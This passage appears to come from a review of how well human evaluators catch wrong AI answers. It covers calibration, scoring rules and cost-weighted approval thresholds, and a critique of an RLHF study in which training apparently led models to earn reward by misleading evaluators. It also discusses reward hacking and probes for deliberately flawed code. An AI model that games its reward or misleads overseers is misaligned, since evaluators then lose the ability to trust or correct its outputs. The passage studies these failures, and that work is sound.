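The second and third rows are good evidence that the full stories produced most of the gain in correctness. But Chandna and colleagues also say that the missing information was entirely responsible for the reward hacking, meaning that the model earned more reward without doing the task better. The second row doesn't support this, because the information was missing there too and the pattern they call reward hacking did not return. The new model or the new prompts must have been enough to prevent it, at least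 in that run.

They reply that the effect may not apply to other models if switching to a newer one removes it, and may not survive more realistic training if small changes to the prompts remove it. Either way, the original result looks fragile. Their definition of reward hacking is also narrow, since it requires correctness to fall. Wen and colleagues describe reward hacking as a large gain in reward without a matching gain in correctness, which could still fit a run that stays close to chance.

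A more important gap for measuring evaluators' mistakes is that nobody judged the new answers. The rerun found 72% of the answers correct and 28% wrong, but it didn't measure how many of the wrong ones people would accept. Chandna and colleagues argue that a model broadly has to exploit the reward model before it can mislead people. That may be necessary for approval to rise while correctness doesn't, but false acceptance can rise without it, even as a model becomes more accurate, as the invented example of training showed.

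The rerun therefore casts doubt on the original finding that RLHF did not make the story model more correct, but it does not show whether better training would also have prevented the rise in false acceptance.

### The reply on realism and intent

According to Chandna and colleagues, the original researchers regard the flaws in the reward models as part of the design. Their first author explained that the task-specific reward model was trained on the verdicts of human judges in an earlier debate experiment, who hadn't seen the whole story either. In a longer reply, the original researchers argue that people with little time can't check every answer against a long article, so withholding the story imitates realistic supervision. They add that popular training software often shortens inputs, and that many companies lack the computing power to train on long texts.

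The argument about limited time has some merit, but it doesn't fit the experiment well, because the evaluators whose mistakes the study measured had access to the story. The judges in the earlier debate experiment had other help, including a tool that verified quotations. The argument is even weaker for the general reward, because Chatbot Arena users write their own prompts and usually know the subject they are asking about.

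The paper also gave readers little chance to weigh these choices. It presented the experiment as a study of "standard, innocuous practices" and did not discuss the shortened stories. An appendix omits the story from its list of the reward model's inputs, but it also omits the story from the answering model's inputs, even though that model saw part of it. A reader could easily have assumed that both lists were abbreviated.

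The original researchers have a better case on intent. They did not tell the model to deceive anyone, train it on deceptive examples or explicitly reward deception. They argue that a flawed reward does not make the resulting behaviour intentional, since every reward model trained on human preferences has flaws. They accept that intention is a matter of degree and that people may disagree about where to draw the line. But they now describe the work as a "model organism", a model set up to exhibit a problem so that researchers can study it, which is a more modest claim than finding the problem in standard training.

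Wen and colleagues put the distinction to practical use when they tested a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. Similar probes had almost perfectly detected flawed programs from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write them. On the programs from the RLHF model, the probe did little better than guessing. Whether or not the RLHF set-up was realistic, this result is a reason not to assume that a detector that works on one kind of flawed program will work on another.

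### What survives and what is in dispute

The critique does not invalidate the finding that people accepted more of the trained models' wrong answers than of the original models' in all three set-ups. Each pair of models differed only in the additional training, so it is also reasonable to conclude that the training caused the rise. Neither conclusion depends on the training being realistic.

The dispute is over whether ordinary RLHF would do the same, and how strongly. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, and they say this has already happened in deployed systems that learned from users' feedback. They object that the experiment gives little information about how often the incentive leads models to mislead people in standard training, and that each fault they found in the experiment would tend to enlarge the effect.

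That objection is convincing for the two story set-ups. Their figures of 24.1 and 23.5 points measure what happened when the reward model could not check the answers, and should not be used as estimates for RLHF in general. The objection applies less to the programming result, because the model was usually given the whole problem and the reward came from running the program. But the programming experiment had the fewest evaluators and the weakest statistical support, and its reward was not learned from people.

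Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) argue more broadly in *Position* that many studies of human-like misbehaviour in AI models need stronger evidence before they can support critical safety decisions. Fluri, who worked on the critique, is a co-author.

Stronger evidence on this question would require human verdicts, but as of October 2026 there appears to be no second published study in which people judged gold-labelled answers from the same model before and after RLHF. The models that Chandna and colleagues trained on full stories would be a good starting point. They were wrong on 51% of the questions before training and 28% after. If those errors were unrelated, both versions would be wrong on about 14% of the questions. Researchers would then need about 1,200 questions to find 173 that both versions answered wrongly, which would match the number of wrong answers per model in the earlier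 sample-size example.

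## Measuring evaluators' confidence as well as their decisions

A false acceptance rate counts a confident approval of a wrong answer the same as a hesitant one. The difference matters because a hesitant approval may lead to a second check, while a confident one usually won't. Researchers can record this difference by asking evaluators how confident they are in each verdict.

### Calibration and the Brier score

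Calibration is how closely an evaluator's stated confidence matches how often they are right at that confidence. If an evaluator is well calibrated, about 80% of the verdicts they give with 80% confidence are right.

The most common summary of stated probabilities is the Brier score, which dates from work on weather forecasts in 1950:

Brier score = average of (stated probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the verdict is right and 0 if it is wrong. Scores range from 0, for an evaluator who is always certain and always right, to 1, for one who is always certain and always wrong, so lower is better. Stating 50% every time gives 0.25. Wrong verdicts raise the total more when the evaluator is more confident, adding 0.81 at 90% confidence but only 0.36 at 60%.

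Suppose an evaluator approves 100 answers, 20 of which are wrong, and there is time to recheck 40 of the 100. The table shows four ways the evaluator might have stated their confidence in these approvals.

| Stated confidence | Average gap between confidence and accuracy | Brier score | Errors found by rechecking the 40 least certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% on all 100 | 0 | 0.160 | About 8 (a random pick) |
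| 95% on 60 (57 right), 57.5% on 40 (23 right) | 0 | 0.126 | 17 |
| 100% on all 100 | 20 points | 0.200 | About 8 (a random pick) |
| 100% on 60 (57 right), 85% on 40 (23 right) | 14 points | 0.158 | 17 |

If an evaluator approves 100 answers and 20 of them are wrong, stating 80% confidence in every approval is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help find the errors. Stating 95% for 60 of the approvals and 57.5% for the other 40 can be just as well calibrated, and it places 17 of the 20 errors in the less confident group. If the evaluator had seen 40 wrong answers in all, a reliable recheck of that group would cut the false acceptance rate from 50% to 7.5%. An evaluator who states complete certainty about every answer gives no warning that any approvals might be wrong.

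The last row shows why the Brier score isn't enough by itself. An evaluator who states 100% and 85% is badly overconfident but sorts the answers as well as the one who states 95% and 57.5%. The resulting score of 0.158 is almost the same as the 0.160 for a flat 80%, which is perfectly calibrated and doesn't sort at all. The two qualities offset each other because the score combines them:

Brier score = s(1 − s) + miscalibration − sorting

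Here s is the share of verdicts that are right. Miscalibration is the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy at each level of confidence. Sorting is the average squared gap between accuracy at each level and overall accuracy. For the last row, this gives 0.16 + 0.032 − 0.034.

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measure calibration and sorting separately in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. They measure calibration by the expected calibration error, which is the average gap in the table's second column. They measure sorting by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. With ties counted as half, the AUC is 0.5 for either flat pattern in the table and 0.78 for either pattern with two levels.

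Checking calibration takes many judgements at each level of confidence. If an evaluator approves 60 answers with 95% confidence and 40 with 57.5% confidence, the margin of error on their accuracy is about 5.5 percentage points for the first group and about 15 for the second. Even an evaluator who was perfectly calibrated in the long run would show an average gap of about 4 points between confidence and accuracy over those 100 approvals. Steyvers and colleagues had too few judgements per person to calculate this gap for individuals, so they calculated it for whole groups.

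### Checking approvals and rejections separately

Good overall calibration can hide overconfident approvals. Suppose an evaluator approves 100 answers and rejects another 100, always with 80% confidence. If 70 of the approvals and 90 of the rejections are right, the evaluator is right 80% of the time and looks perfectly calibrated. But 30% of the approvals are wrong, when 80% confidence implies 20%. This doesn't show in the overall figure because the evaluator is underconfident by the same amount when rejecting answers.

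The problem is easier to see if researchers ask how likely the answer is to be correct, instead of how likely the verdict is to be right. A rejection with 80% confidence then becomes a 20% chance that the answer is correct. On this scale, the evaluator gave 80% to answers that were correct 70% of the time, and 20% to answers that were correct 10% of the time. Both estimates are ten points too high, so the evaluator consistently overrates the answers. The Brier score is the same on either scale.

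Researchers can't check evaluators' calibration on wrong answers alone, because every approval in that group is a mistake, however confident the evaluator was. They can still report how confident evaluators were in those approvals.

### Confidence in mistaken approvals after RLHF

In their RLHF experiment, Wen and colleagues measured evaluators' confidence by having them give verdicts on a five-level scale. After the model's RLHF training, evaluators approved more of its wrong answers about stories with 100% confidence. In programming, the additional mistaken approvals came mainly at 75% confidence. The researchers suggest that the programmers knew the problems were hard and hesitated to declare any program free of bugs.

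They call these results preliminary. The figures cover only wrong answers, so they can't show whether calibration got worse. If evaluators also approved more correct answers with 100% confidence, an approval at that level might have been as reliable as before.

A further difficulty is how the researchers paid the programmers. A right verdict earned $9 at 100% confidence and $4 at 75%. "Not sure" earned $2. A wrong verdict earned $2 at 75% and $1 at 100%. If p is the evaluator's belief that the verdict is right, the expected payment is 1 + 8p dollars for reporting 100% and 2 + 2p dollars for reporting 75%:

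| Belief that the verdict is right | Expected pay at 100% | Expected pay at 75% | Pay for "not sure" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $5.00 | $3.00 | $2.00 |
| 60% | $5.80 | $3.20 | $2.00 |
| 75% | $7.00 | $3.50 | $2.00 |
| 90% | $8.20 | $3.80 | $2.00 |

Reporting 100% pays more on average whenever p is above one sixth. An evaluator's belief in their own verdict should never be below one half, since they would switch verdicts if they thought theirs was probably wrong. An evaluator who wanted to maximize expected pay would therefore always report 100%, even if they had chosen the verdict by tossing a coin.

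Many of the programmers reported 75% rather than 100%. Some may have been reporting honestly at their own expense, and others may have wanted to avoid the $1 payment. Their figures probably partly reflect what they believed, but nobody can tell which reports of 100% reflected near-certainty and which were just good bets. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that they were trying to discourage "not sure" and warn readers not to treat the confidence labels as true probabilities.

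For stories, the researchers paid $3 for a right verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one, regardless of the confidence evaluators reported. Evaluators therefore had no financial reason to exaggerate their confidence or to report it carefully. The contrast between the tasks somewhat supports the researchers' explanation, because the programmers hesitated to claim certainty even though their payments favoured it. Within each task, the payments were the same for both models, so they can't by themselves explain a change after training.

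Discouraging "not sure" responses can also raise false acceptance, because undecided evaluators who guess will sometimes accept a wrong answer that would otherwise have counted as rejected.

### Paying for honest confidence

A proper scoring rule is a payment scheme under which people maximize their expected pay by reporting what they really believe. One such scheme starts from a fixed sum and subtracts an amount proportional to the squared error in the Brier score. Someone who believes that an answer has probability p of being correct, but reports q, should expect a squared error of

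p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The report affects only the last term, which is smallest when q equals p. Exaggerating in either direction therefore lowers expected pay.

Wen and colleagues could have kept their highest and lowest payments by paying $9 minus $8 times the squared error. The last column of the next table adds a $1 bonus for a right verdict:

| Report | Actual payment (right / wrong) | $9 minus $8 × squared error (right / wrong) | With the $1 bonus (right / wrong) |
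|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $9 / $1 | $9 / $1 | $10 / $1 |
| 75% | $4 / $2 | $8.50 / $4.50 | $9.50 / $4.50 |
| "Not sure" | $2 | $7 | $7 |

Without the bonus, evaluators earn the most by reporting the confidence level closest to what they believe. That means reporting 100% when their belief is above 87.5%, 75% when it is between 62.5% and 87.5%, and "not sure" when it is below 62.5%.

The drawback is that someone who marks every program "not sure" without reading it earns $7 per program. The $1 bonus removes most of that incentive. Anyone who leans even slightly one way now earns more on average by reporting 75% than "not sure", while reporting 100% still pays best only for someone more than 87.5% confident. The researchers could therefore have discouraged "not sure" without encouraging false certainty, although a report of 75% would then cover a wide range of beliefs.

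These calculations assume that people care only about their average pay. Someone who dislikes risk may still choose "not sure" because its payment is guaranteed.

### One adviser or two

Researchers have also used the Brier score to compare ways of assisting evaluators. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, had people judge whether claims about COVID-19 were true or false. The gold labels came from experts who had checked the claims against journal articles. In some sessions, one AI adviser argued for a side the researchers had assigned, which was correct about half the time. In others, two AI advisers argued for opposite sides. Each format had 448 sessions of three rounds, and people could question the advisers. Participants gave a verdict and a confidence rating from 0 to 100 before and after the advice.

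| | Accuracy, before and after | Brier score, before and after | Brier score for one flat, calibrated figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two advisers (debate) | 63.2% → 70.1% | 0.272 → 0.231 | 0.233 → 0.210 |
| One adviser | 61.4% → 60.0% | 0.266 → 0.335 | 0.237 → 0.240 |

The last column, calculated from the accuracy figures, shows the Brier score people would have got by stating the group's accuracy as their confidence in every verdict. It helps separate changes in confidence from changes in accuracy. With one adviser, the fall in accuracy explains only about 0.003 of the 0.069 rise in the Brier score. Nearly all of the rise came from confidence that no longer matched the verdicts. With a debate, the rise in accuracy explains over half of the improvement in the score.

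Rahman and colleagues describe the lower Brier score after debate as better calibration, but the score also reflects accuracy and how well the ratings separate right from wrong. Their calibration curves show overconfidence in both formats, mostly at ratings above 80%. Even after a debate, people's ratings scored worse than a constant rating of 70% would have.

Some of the poor scores may come from the rating scale. The researchers classed initial confidence of up to 40% as "low". But on a true-or-false question, someone who gives their own verdict less than a 50% chance should choose the other one. Some people were probably rating how sure they felt, with zero meaning they had no idea. If the researchers scored these ratings as probabilities, a right verdict rated 30 added 0.49 to the total, more than a wrong verdict rated 60 would. Asking for the probability that the claim is true would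 avoid the ambiguity.

The comparison between formats also has a weakness, because people weren't randomly assigned to them. The researchers ran the single-adviser sessions first, with 68 people, and then chose 51 of them for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The debate group therefore had more practice and stronger reasoners. Its Brier score before any advice was no better than the other group's, but better reasoners may still gain more from hearing two sides.

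The published counts also allow an estimate of false acceptance with one adviser. When the adviser was wrong, people ended up agreeing with it in about 144 of 230 sessions (63%). In 90 of the 230 sessions (39%), they already held the wrong view before hearing any argument. When the adviser was right, people ended up rejecting its answer in about 35 of 218 sessions (16%). The debates have no matching rates because the two advisers did not give one shared answer to accept or reject.

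People who kept a wrong answer could still become more confident in it. Among participants with mainstream views on COVID-19 who were wrong both before and after the session, confidence rose by 20.0% with one adviser and by 9.9% with a debate.

### When research makes people more confident

Participants in that experiment had no outside sources, so they couldn't check what an adviser told them. In their second study, Recchia and colleagues let people look for independent evidence. They recruited 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom, who worked through 48 two-option questions on law, surgery and Lojban over several weeks. An AI model's written answers were right 75% of the time, but the researchers told participants only that the answers were right most of the time.

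Participants moved a slider to show how likely they thought each option was to be correct. They did this before seeing the AI's answer, after reading it, and after about 20 minutes of online research. Half of them received AI-written suggestions about what to look up, which did not improve their accuracy.

Doing research made people more confident even in wrong answers. Their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so they did learn something from their searches. But if people read the evidence correctly, research should on average lower their confidence in wrong answers, even if it sometimes misleads them.

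Despite their extra confidence, participants were no more accurate than if they had accepted every answer. Their final accuracy was 74%, or 73% with the AI's suggestions, compared with 75% for the AI alone. Ten people who researched the questions without seeing the AI's answers also reached 73%, though their individual results varied widely.

Recchia and colleagues blame confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. They suggest that participants became more confident in an answer whenever they found support for any claim in it, even if the claim didn't settle the question. This explanation is plausible, but the analysis was exploratory, and only about 12 of the 48 answers were wrong. If the easiest-to-find sources on those few questions were misleading, even careful readers could have grown more confident in the wrong answers. A better test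 would randomly assign people to see the AI's answer, the opposite answer or no answer before researching the same questions.

Confidence in wrong answers also rose among participants who could earn a $15 bonus for every right answer. But the bonus depended only on which option they rated above 50%, so it encouraged them to find the right option without giving them a reason to state their confidence accurately.

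Recchia and colleagues' first study also shows why researchers should measure evaluators' confidence separately on the model's wrong answers. The people who deferred more to the model got the better Brier score because the model was usually right.

### What models know and what people think they know

Sometimes a model has information about its own reliability that the evaluator doesn't see. Steyvers and colleagues measured this by comparing people's confidence in a model's answers with the model's own. They calculated the model's confidence from the probabilities it assigned to possible answers, or to its own answer being true. People saw only the question, the answer and the model's explanation, and estimated the chance that the answer was correct.

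The researchers call the difference in calibration the "calibration gap" and the difference in sorting the "discrimination gap". With ordinary explanations, the AUC figures were:

| Model and task | Model's own confidence | People's confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple-choice questions | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM2, multiple-choice questions | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o, trivia questions | 0.781 | 0.592 |

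People sorted right answers from wrong ones only slightly better than chance. Under the signal detection model with equal-width curves, their figures correspond to a d′ of 0.3 to 0.4, compared with 0.9 to 1.1 for the AI models. These AI models are several generations old, so the figures are more useful for understanding the method than for judging current systems.

On the multiple-choice questions, people were also much too confident in the answers. The choice of questions could explain part of this. To cover the full range of model confidence, the researchers included many questions on which the model was unsure, and GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 were right only about half the time. Someone who expected the model to do as well as it does on an ordinary mix of questions would have overestimated it here, even if they read every explanation correctly. The choice of questions less easily explains why people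 were poor at telling right answers from wrong ones, because adding the same amount to every estimate leaves the AUC unchanged.

A second experiment varied the explanations. People were most confident when an explanation began with "I am sure", less confident with "I am somewhat sure", and least confident with "I am not sure". Longer explanations also made them more confident, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their average AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when the model gave only its answer and a statement of how sure it was. An evaluator's confidence may therefore rise only because the explanations are longer.

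Steyvers and colleagues then estimated what would happen if the wording always matched the model's confidence. They kept only the ratings from cases where it already did, such as "I am not sure" when the model's confidence was low. Both gaps were narrower in this subset than with ordinary explanations.

The estimate is encouraging, but nobody in the experiment used a system that consistently matched its wording to its confidence. UC Irvine (2025), announcing the study's publication in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, reported Steyvers as saying that AI tools can be trained to give explanations that help users gauge uncertainty. The researchers did not train a model to do this, but prompted models for each wording and selected the matching cases afterwards. People who regularly used a system with matched wording might learn to rely on the wording or stop noticing it.

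The matched wording also didn't help people answer the multiple-choice questions themselves. Across those experiments, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. They could recognise more of the doubtful answers but couldn't reliably correct them, so the benefit would depend on having someone more reliable recheck those answers.

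It would also depend on the model's confidence being accurate. In a preregistered study, *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Moore (2026) found that current models are still overconfident on average, particularly on hard tasks, and underconfident on the easiest ones. Passing on their confidence unchanged would make evaluators overconfident on the hard questions, where errors are most likely. It could still help evaluators decide what to recheck, because even confidence that is consistently too high can be lower for wrong answers than for right ones.

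## Deciding which error to reduce, and how

Many changes that make evaluators accept fewer wrong answers also make them reject more correct ones. Choosing such a change means deciding how much worse one mistake is than the other.

The usual argument for treating false acceptance as the more serious error is that people use an approved answer, or a developer rewards the model for it, usually without checking it again. A rejected answer can go to a second reviewer, or the model can try again.

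*Give Up to Get More* (2026) studies a setting with this asymmetry, in which a model makes repeated attempts at a set of problems and an automated checker judges each attempt. A false rejection leads to another attempt, but after a false acceptance the problem leaves the pool with a wrong answer. Repeated attempts also make a false acceptance more likely. If a model always gets a problem wrong and each wrong answer has an independent 10% chance of approval, there is an 81% chance that the checker approves at least one of 16 attempts.

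In training, rewarding a wrong answer makes similar answers more likely, while failing to reward a correct one may only slow learning. *Checking the Checkers* reports that, for automated checkers with the same J, false acceptances harm training more than false rejections. The harm is greatest when the model can find and repeat the errors that earn a reward, and training can then stall or collapse. Random errors mostly delay learning. The paper describes the evidence as strong in a narrow set of settings and thin elsewhere.

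Which wrong answers an evaluator accepts can matter as much as how often it accepts them. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), an automated checker accepted wrong numerical answers that were close to the right one. Training went worse when the wrong answers it accepted were all too high or all too low, because the reward then pushed the model to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

### When a false rejection costs more

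Each premise of that argument can be false. Some approved errors do get another look, because people notice them when they use the answer. A program that crashes the first time someone runs it may do little harm compared with one that corrupts records without anyone noticing.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) notes that rigid automated checkers in mathematics often reject valid answers, which leaves the model with less to learn from. The researchers added an appeals step, in which a language model rechecked rejected answers. Ordinary RLHF has no such step, so mistaken rejections go uncorrected.

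The evidence from training is also mixed. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) added random errors to an automated reward and measured how many tests the trained model's answers passed. The best average score was 0.878 with 50% false acceptance and 5% false rejection, and 0.896 with the rates swapped. Each figure comes from a single training run, and the paper says such differences do not establish a general preference for either error.

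Delay can also make a rejection effectively final. If a doctor dismisses an AI system's correct warning about a patient, and a second doctor confirms the warning the next day, it may be too late. When correct answers are rare, each one lost matters more. Someone screening thousands of candidate drugs may be willing to run extra laboratory tests on bad candidates to avoid discarding the only good one.

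Minimizing false acceptances can't be the only aim, because an evaluator can reduce them to zero by rejecting every answer unread. A sensible policy has to account for the harm done by both kinds of error.

### The cost rule

Let L_FA be the loss from accepting a wrong answer, L_FR the loss from rejecting a correct one, and p the probability that the answer is correct. Right verdicts cost nothing. The expected losses are then

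approve: (1 − p) × L_FA

reject: p × L_FR

Approving has the lower expected loss when (1 − p) × L_FA is less than p × L_FR, which means when

p > L_FA / (L_FA + L_FR)

If accepting a wrong answer is as bad as rejecting a right one, the evaluator should approve any answer that is more likely right than wrong. If it is four times as bad, the evaluator should approve only answers that are more than 80% likely to be right.

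*When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) derives the same rule for deciding whether to keep a donated kidney in the normal allocation sequence. It reports results for all seven loss ratios chosen in advance, with bars ranging from 91% to 10%. Studies of evaluators could do the same, since people who rely on the answers will often disagree about the ratio.

Under the signal detection model, the threshold that gives the lowest expected loss is

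c = ln[((1 − s) × L_FA) / (s × L_FR)] / d′

The next table applies it to 1,000 answers, of which 700 are correct, and an evaluator with a d′ of 1.5. A false rejection has a weight of 1 and a false acceptance has a weight of 4.

| Policy | Wrong answers accepted, out of 300 | Correct answers rejected, out of 700 | Accuracy | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve everything | 300 | 0 | 70% | 1,200 |
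| Fewest mistakes (c = −0.56) | 128 | 66 | 80.6% | 578 |
| Lowest loss (c = 0.36) | 40 | 244 | 71.6% | 404 |
| Reject everything | 0 | 700 | 30% | 700 |

Minimizing total loss instead of the number of mistakes cuts the loss by 30% but lowers accuracy by nine points. *Risk-Calibrated Process Capability Approval with Finite Samples* (2026) describes the same tradeoff in approving industrial processes. As the loss from a false acceptance rises relative to the loss from a false rejection, the approval rule accepts fewer bad processes and rejects more good ones, especially those close to the limit.

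The rule gives very different results when correct answers are rare. Suppose only 20 of 1,000 answers are correct and d′ is still 1.5. With an 80% bar, the evaluator would reject practically all 20. If rejecting a correct answer is instead 50 times as bad as accepting a wrong one, the bar falls to about 2%. The evaluator then accepts about 16 of the 20 correct answers and about 226 wrong ones.

### The price of a second look

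The rule above treats rejection as final. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) adds the option of sending a case to a human expert. The cost of that option is the price of the review plus the expert's error rate times the loss from a mistake.

Suppose that accepting a wrong answer costs $400 and finally rejecting a correct one costs $100, so the bar without a recheck is 80%. A recheck costs $20, and the reviewer is wrong 10% of the time. The expected cost of a recheck is

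20 + 0.1 × [100p + 400(1 − p)] = 60 − 30p dollars

Comparing the cost of rechecking with the cost of each immediate verdict gives three ranges of probability. The evaluator should approve answers that are more than 92% likely to be correct, reject those below 46%, and send the rest for a recheck. If a recheck cost $80, it would never be worth paying for. The option to recheck therefore makes false rejection less serious only when the recheck is cheap and reliable enough.

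The calculation also assumes that the reviewer's mistakes are unrelated to the evaluator's. If both misunderstand the same technical term, the reviewer may also reject a correct answer that the evaluator rejected.

### How overconfidence defeats the rule

The rule depends on the actual probability that an answer is correct, but evaluators can only estimate it. Suppose that answers an evaluator rates as 80% likely to be correct are really correct 60% of the time. Following the rule, the evaluator approves them. With losses of 4 and 1, each approval has an expected loss of 1.6, compared with 0.6 for rejecting the answer.

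This evaluator is effectively using a bar of 60%, which would be right if a false acceptance were only 1.5 times as bad as a false rejection. Nobody chose that ratio, and the evaluator may believe they are being strict.

An explanation can have this effect just by raising people's confidence. In one of three studies in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), showing people an AI's prediction made them more accurate, and adding an explanation made them more confident but no more accurate. If the confidence required for approval stays fixed, this extra confidence leads people to approve more answers without better grounds for doing so.

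*Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026), which deals with computer security alerts, therefore applies the rule to calibrated confidence. Researchers can do the same for people by first having them judge answers with gold labels. If the answers that someone rates at 95% turn out to be correct 80% of the time, that person should approve only at 95% or above. The correction works only if the person's confidence varies with the chance that an answer is correct. It may also stop working when the model changes, since people could give the same 95% rating to worse answers from a more persuasive model.

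### Source text, passages and explanations

A stricter standard reduces false acceptances, but it also makes evaluators reject more right answers. Better information can reduce one error without increasing the other only if it helps evaluators tell right answers from wrong ones. If it just makes them stricter or more lenient, developers might get the same result more easily by changing the instructions.

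Irons and colleagues compared three kinds of information for checking AI answers. Their 162 participants checked details, such as where a study took place or what it found, that an AI system had supposedly extracted from three news articles about threatened animals. One group could open the full article. Another saw the three paragraphs that best matched the answer, chosen by a standard search method. The third saw an explanation written by a language model. About 30% of the answers were wrong.

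The paper reports approval and accuracy for each group, and with the share of correct answers these determine both error rates:

false acceptance rate = ½ × [1 + (approval rate − accuracy) / (1 − s)]

| Evaluators saw | Accuracy | Approval rate | False acceptance rate | False rejection rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 85.7% | 71.5% | 26% | 9% | 2.0 | −0.35 |
| Three passages | 83.1% | 64.7% | 19% | 16% | 1.9 | −0.07 |
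| AI explanation | 80.8% | 86.5% | 60% | 2% | 1.8 | −1.15 |

People who saw explanations accepted more than twice as many wrong answers as those who had the article. Accuracy and average confidence did not differ significantly between the groups, so comparing them would not have revealed this problem. The values of d′ are also close, which suggests that the explanations mainly lowered the approval threshold. These estimates are rough, especially for the explanation group, whose false rejection rate is close to zero.

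The instructions probably contributed. Participants read that a different AI would check the answer and explain why it thought the answer was right or wrong. But the researchers had asked the model to justify every answer, though it sometimes argued against wrong ones anyway. Participants who believed they were reading an independent check had good reason to approve answers more readily.

If a false acceptance is counted as four times as bad as a false rejection, the total loss per 100 answers is 38 with the full article, 34 with the passages and 73 with the explanations. The passages give a lower loss than the article whenever a false acceptance is more than about 2.2 times as bad as a false rejection. The explanations would be the best choice only if a false rejection were about twice as bad as a false acceptance. People decided fastest with the explanations (25 seconds), followed by the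 passages (33 seconds) and the article (46 seconds).

The best choice may depend on the type of answer. For single facts, accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. For lists and summaries, people shown the full article were more accurate than people shown explanations, who approved far more answers. This analysis was exploratory, and the participants were members of the public with little stake in the data.

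*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found a similar trade-off when people received advice from an AI system that was right 75% of the time. Some saw only its overall recommendation, while others also saw separate advice for each type of input, along with explanations. The richer display raised false acceptance from 56% to 65% and lowered false rejection from 32% to 23%. The share of right decisions rose from 61.8% to 66.9%, mostly because people accepted more advice and most of the advice was correct, while d′ hardly changed (0.31 and 0.38). If a false acceptance counts four times as much as a false rejection, the gain disappears, with a loss of about 80 per 100 decisions for the simple display and 82 for the richer one.

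*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) also reports that different explanation styles changed how often people relied on an AI's prediction, with no corresponding change in accuracy or calibration.

### Arguments for and against an answer

One-sided explanations do little to help evaluators find errors, so researchers have tried showing arguments on both sides. Palod and colleagues did this with one of five groups of 25 people in an experiment using science and mathematics problems. Two other groups saw the model's reasoning trace (the text it generated before answering) or a summary of it.

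The paper's headline measure is false trust, the share of approvals that are wrong, but it also gives the figures needed for both error rates:

| Evaluators saw | False acceptance rate | False rejection rate | Share of approvals that are wrong | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 54.2% | 39.6% | 47.3% | 0.16 |
| Argument for the answer | 58.0% | 26.0% | 43.9% | 0.44 |
| Summary of the reasoning | 51.0% | 34.0% | 43.6% | 0.39 |
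| Full reasoning trace | 54.0% | 25.0% | 41.9% | 0.57 |
| Arguments for and against | 46.9% | 32.3% | 40.9% | 0.54 |

Palod and colleagues' figures don't support their conclusion that only the two-sided arguments improved people's ability to tell correct answers from wrong ones. With the reasoning trace, d′ was about as high as with the two-sided arguments, and the summary also lowered both error rates. The two-sided arguments produced the lowest false acceptance rate, and the trace the lowest false rejection rate. On problems that people said they couldn't solve, accuracy was slightly higher and false trust slightly lower with the trace than with the two-sided arguments.

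With only about 100 wrong answers and 100 correct ones per group, a difference in d′ between two groups has a margin of error of about 0.5, even before allowing for repeated judgements. In every condition, the gain over the answer-only group is smaller than that margin, so the data can't establish that any of these explanations improved discrimination, let alone which improved it most.

People's ratings of explanations are no substitute for measuring errors. When participants rated a reasoning trace as helpful, they approved 87% of the answers, and 56% of their verdicts were right. When they rated it as unhelpful, they approved 36% of the answers, and 67% of their verdicts were right.

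The share of approvals that are wrong can be checked directly against the cost rule. Under an 80% bar, no more than 20% of approvals should be wrong, and here at least 40.9% were. With a 4-to-1 loss ratio, two-sided arguments gave a loss of 110 per 100 answers, while rejecting everything would have given a loss of 50. The participants had no reason to be that strict, because they earned the same bonus for correctly approving an answer as for correctly rejecting one. But with half of the answers wrong and evaluators barely able to tell which, no type of explanation in the study made approval worthwhile at that ratio.

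The first study by Recchia and colleagues gives better evidence for two-sided arguments. Half of the participants read the model's arguments for both answers before questioning it. Their final accuracy was 73%, compared with 69% for the others. The gain was significant only on the questions the model had got wrong.

Overall, false acceptance was 62.5% and false rejection was about 18%, counting undecided people as mistaken. These figures also allow a rough estimate for each half. The four-point gap amounts to about 15 more right verdicts out of 384. If all of these came from the roughly 96 questions the model got wrong, the arguments lowered false acceptance from about 70% to 55% and left false rejection unchanged. The reported p-value (below 0.001) suggests a larger fall, perhaps 23 points, with a small rise in false rejection.

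Discrimination improved on either estimate, with d′ rising from 0.3 or 0.4 to about 0.8. If evaluators had only applied a stricter threshold, cutting false acceptance from 70% to 55% would have raised false rejection from 18% to about 31% and lowered overall accuracy.

Reading arguments for both sides also made people move less towards the model's answer during the conversation. The arguments for the other answer may have helped them notice contradictions, which many successful participants found by questioning the model. Looking for contradictions would be less effective against a model whose wrong answers were consistent. The result is also exploratory, and some participants succeeded because the model changed sides.

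Judged by accuracy, neither half did better than someone who accepted every answer, which would have been right 75% of the time. A 4-to-1 loss ratio changes the comparison. Using the more cautious of the two estimates, the loss per 100 answers was:

| Policy | Loss per 100 answers |
|---|---|
| Accept every answer | 100 |
| Question the model without reading both arguments | 84 |
| Reject every answer | 75 |
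| Read both arguments, then question the model | 68 |

Only people who read both arguments did better than a policy that needs no evaluator. A conclusion that human checking adds nothing would therefore depend on treating the two errors as equally bad.

### Corrected and misled by debate

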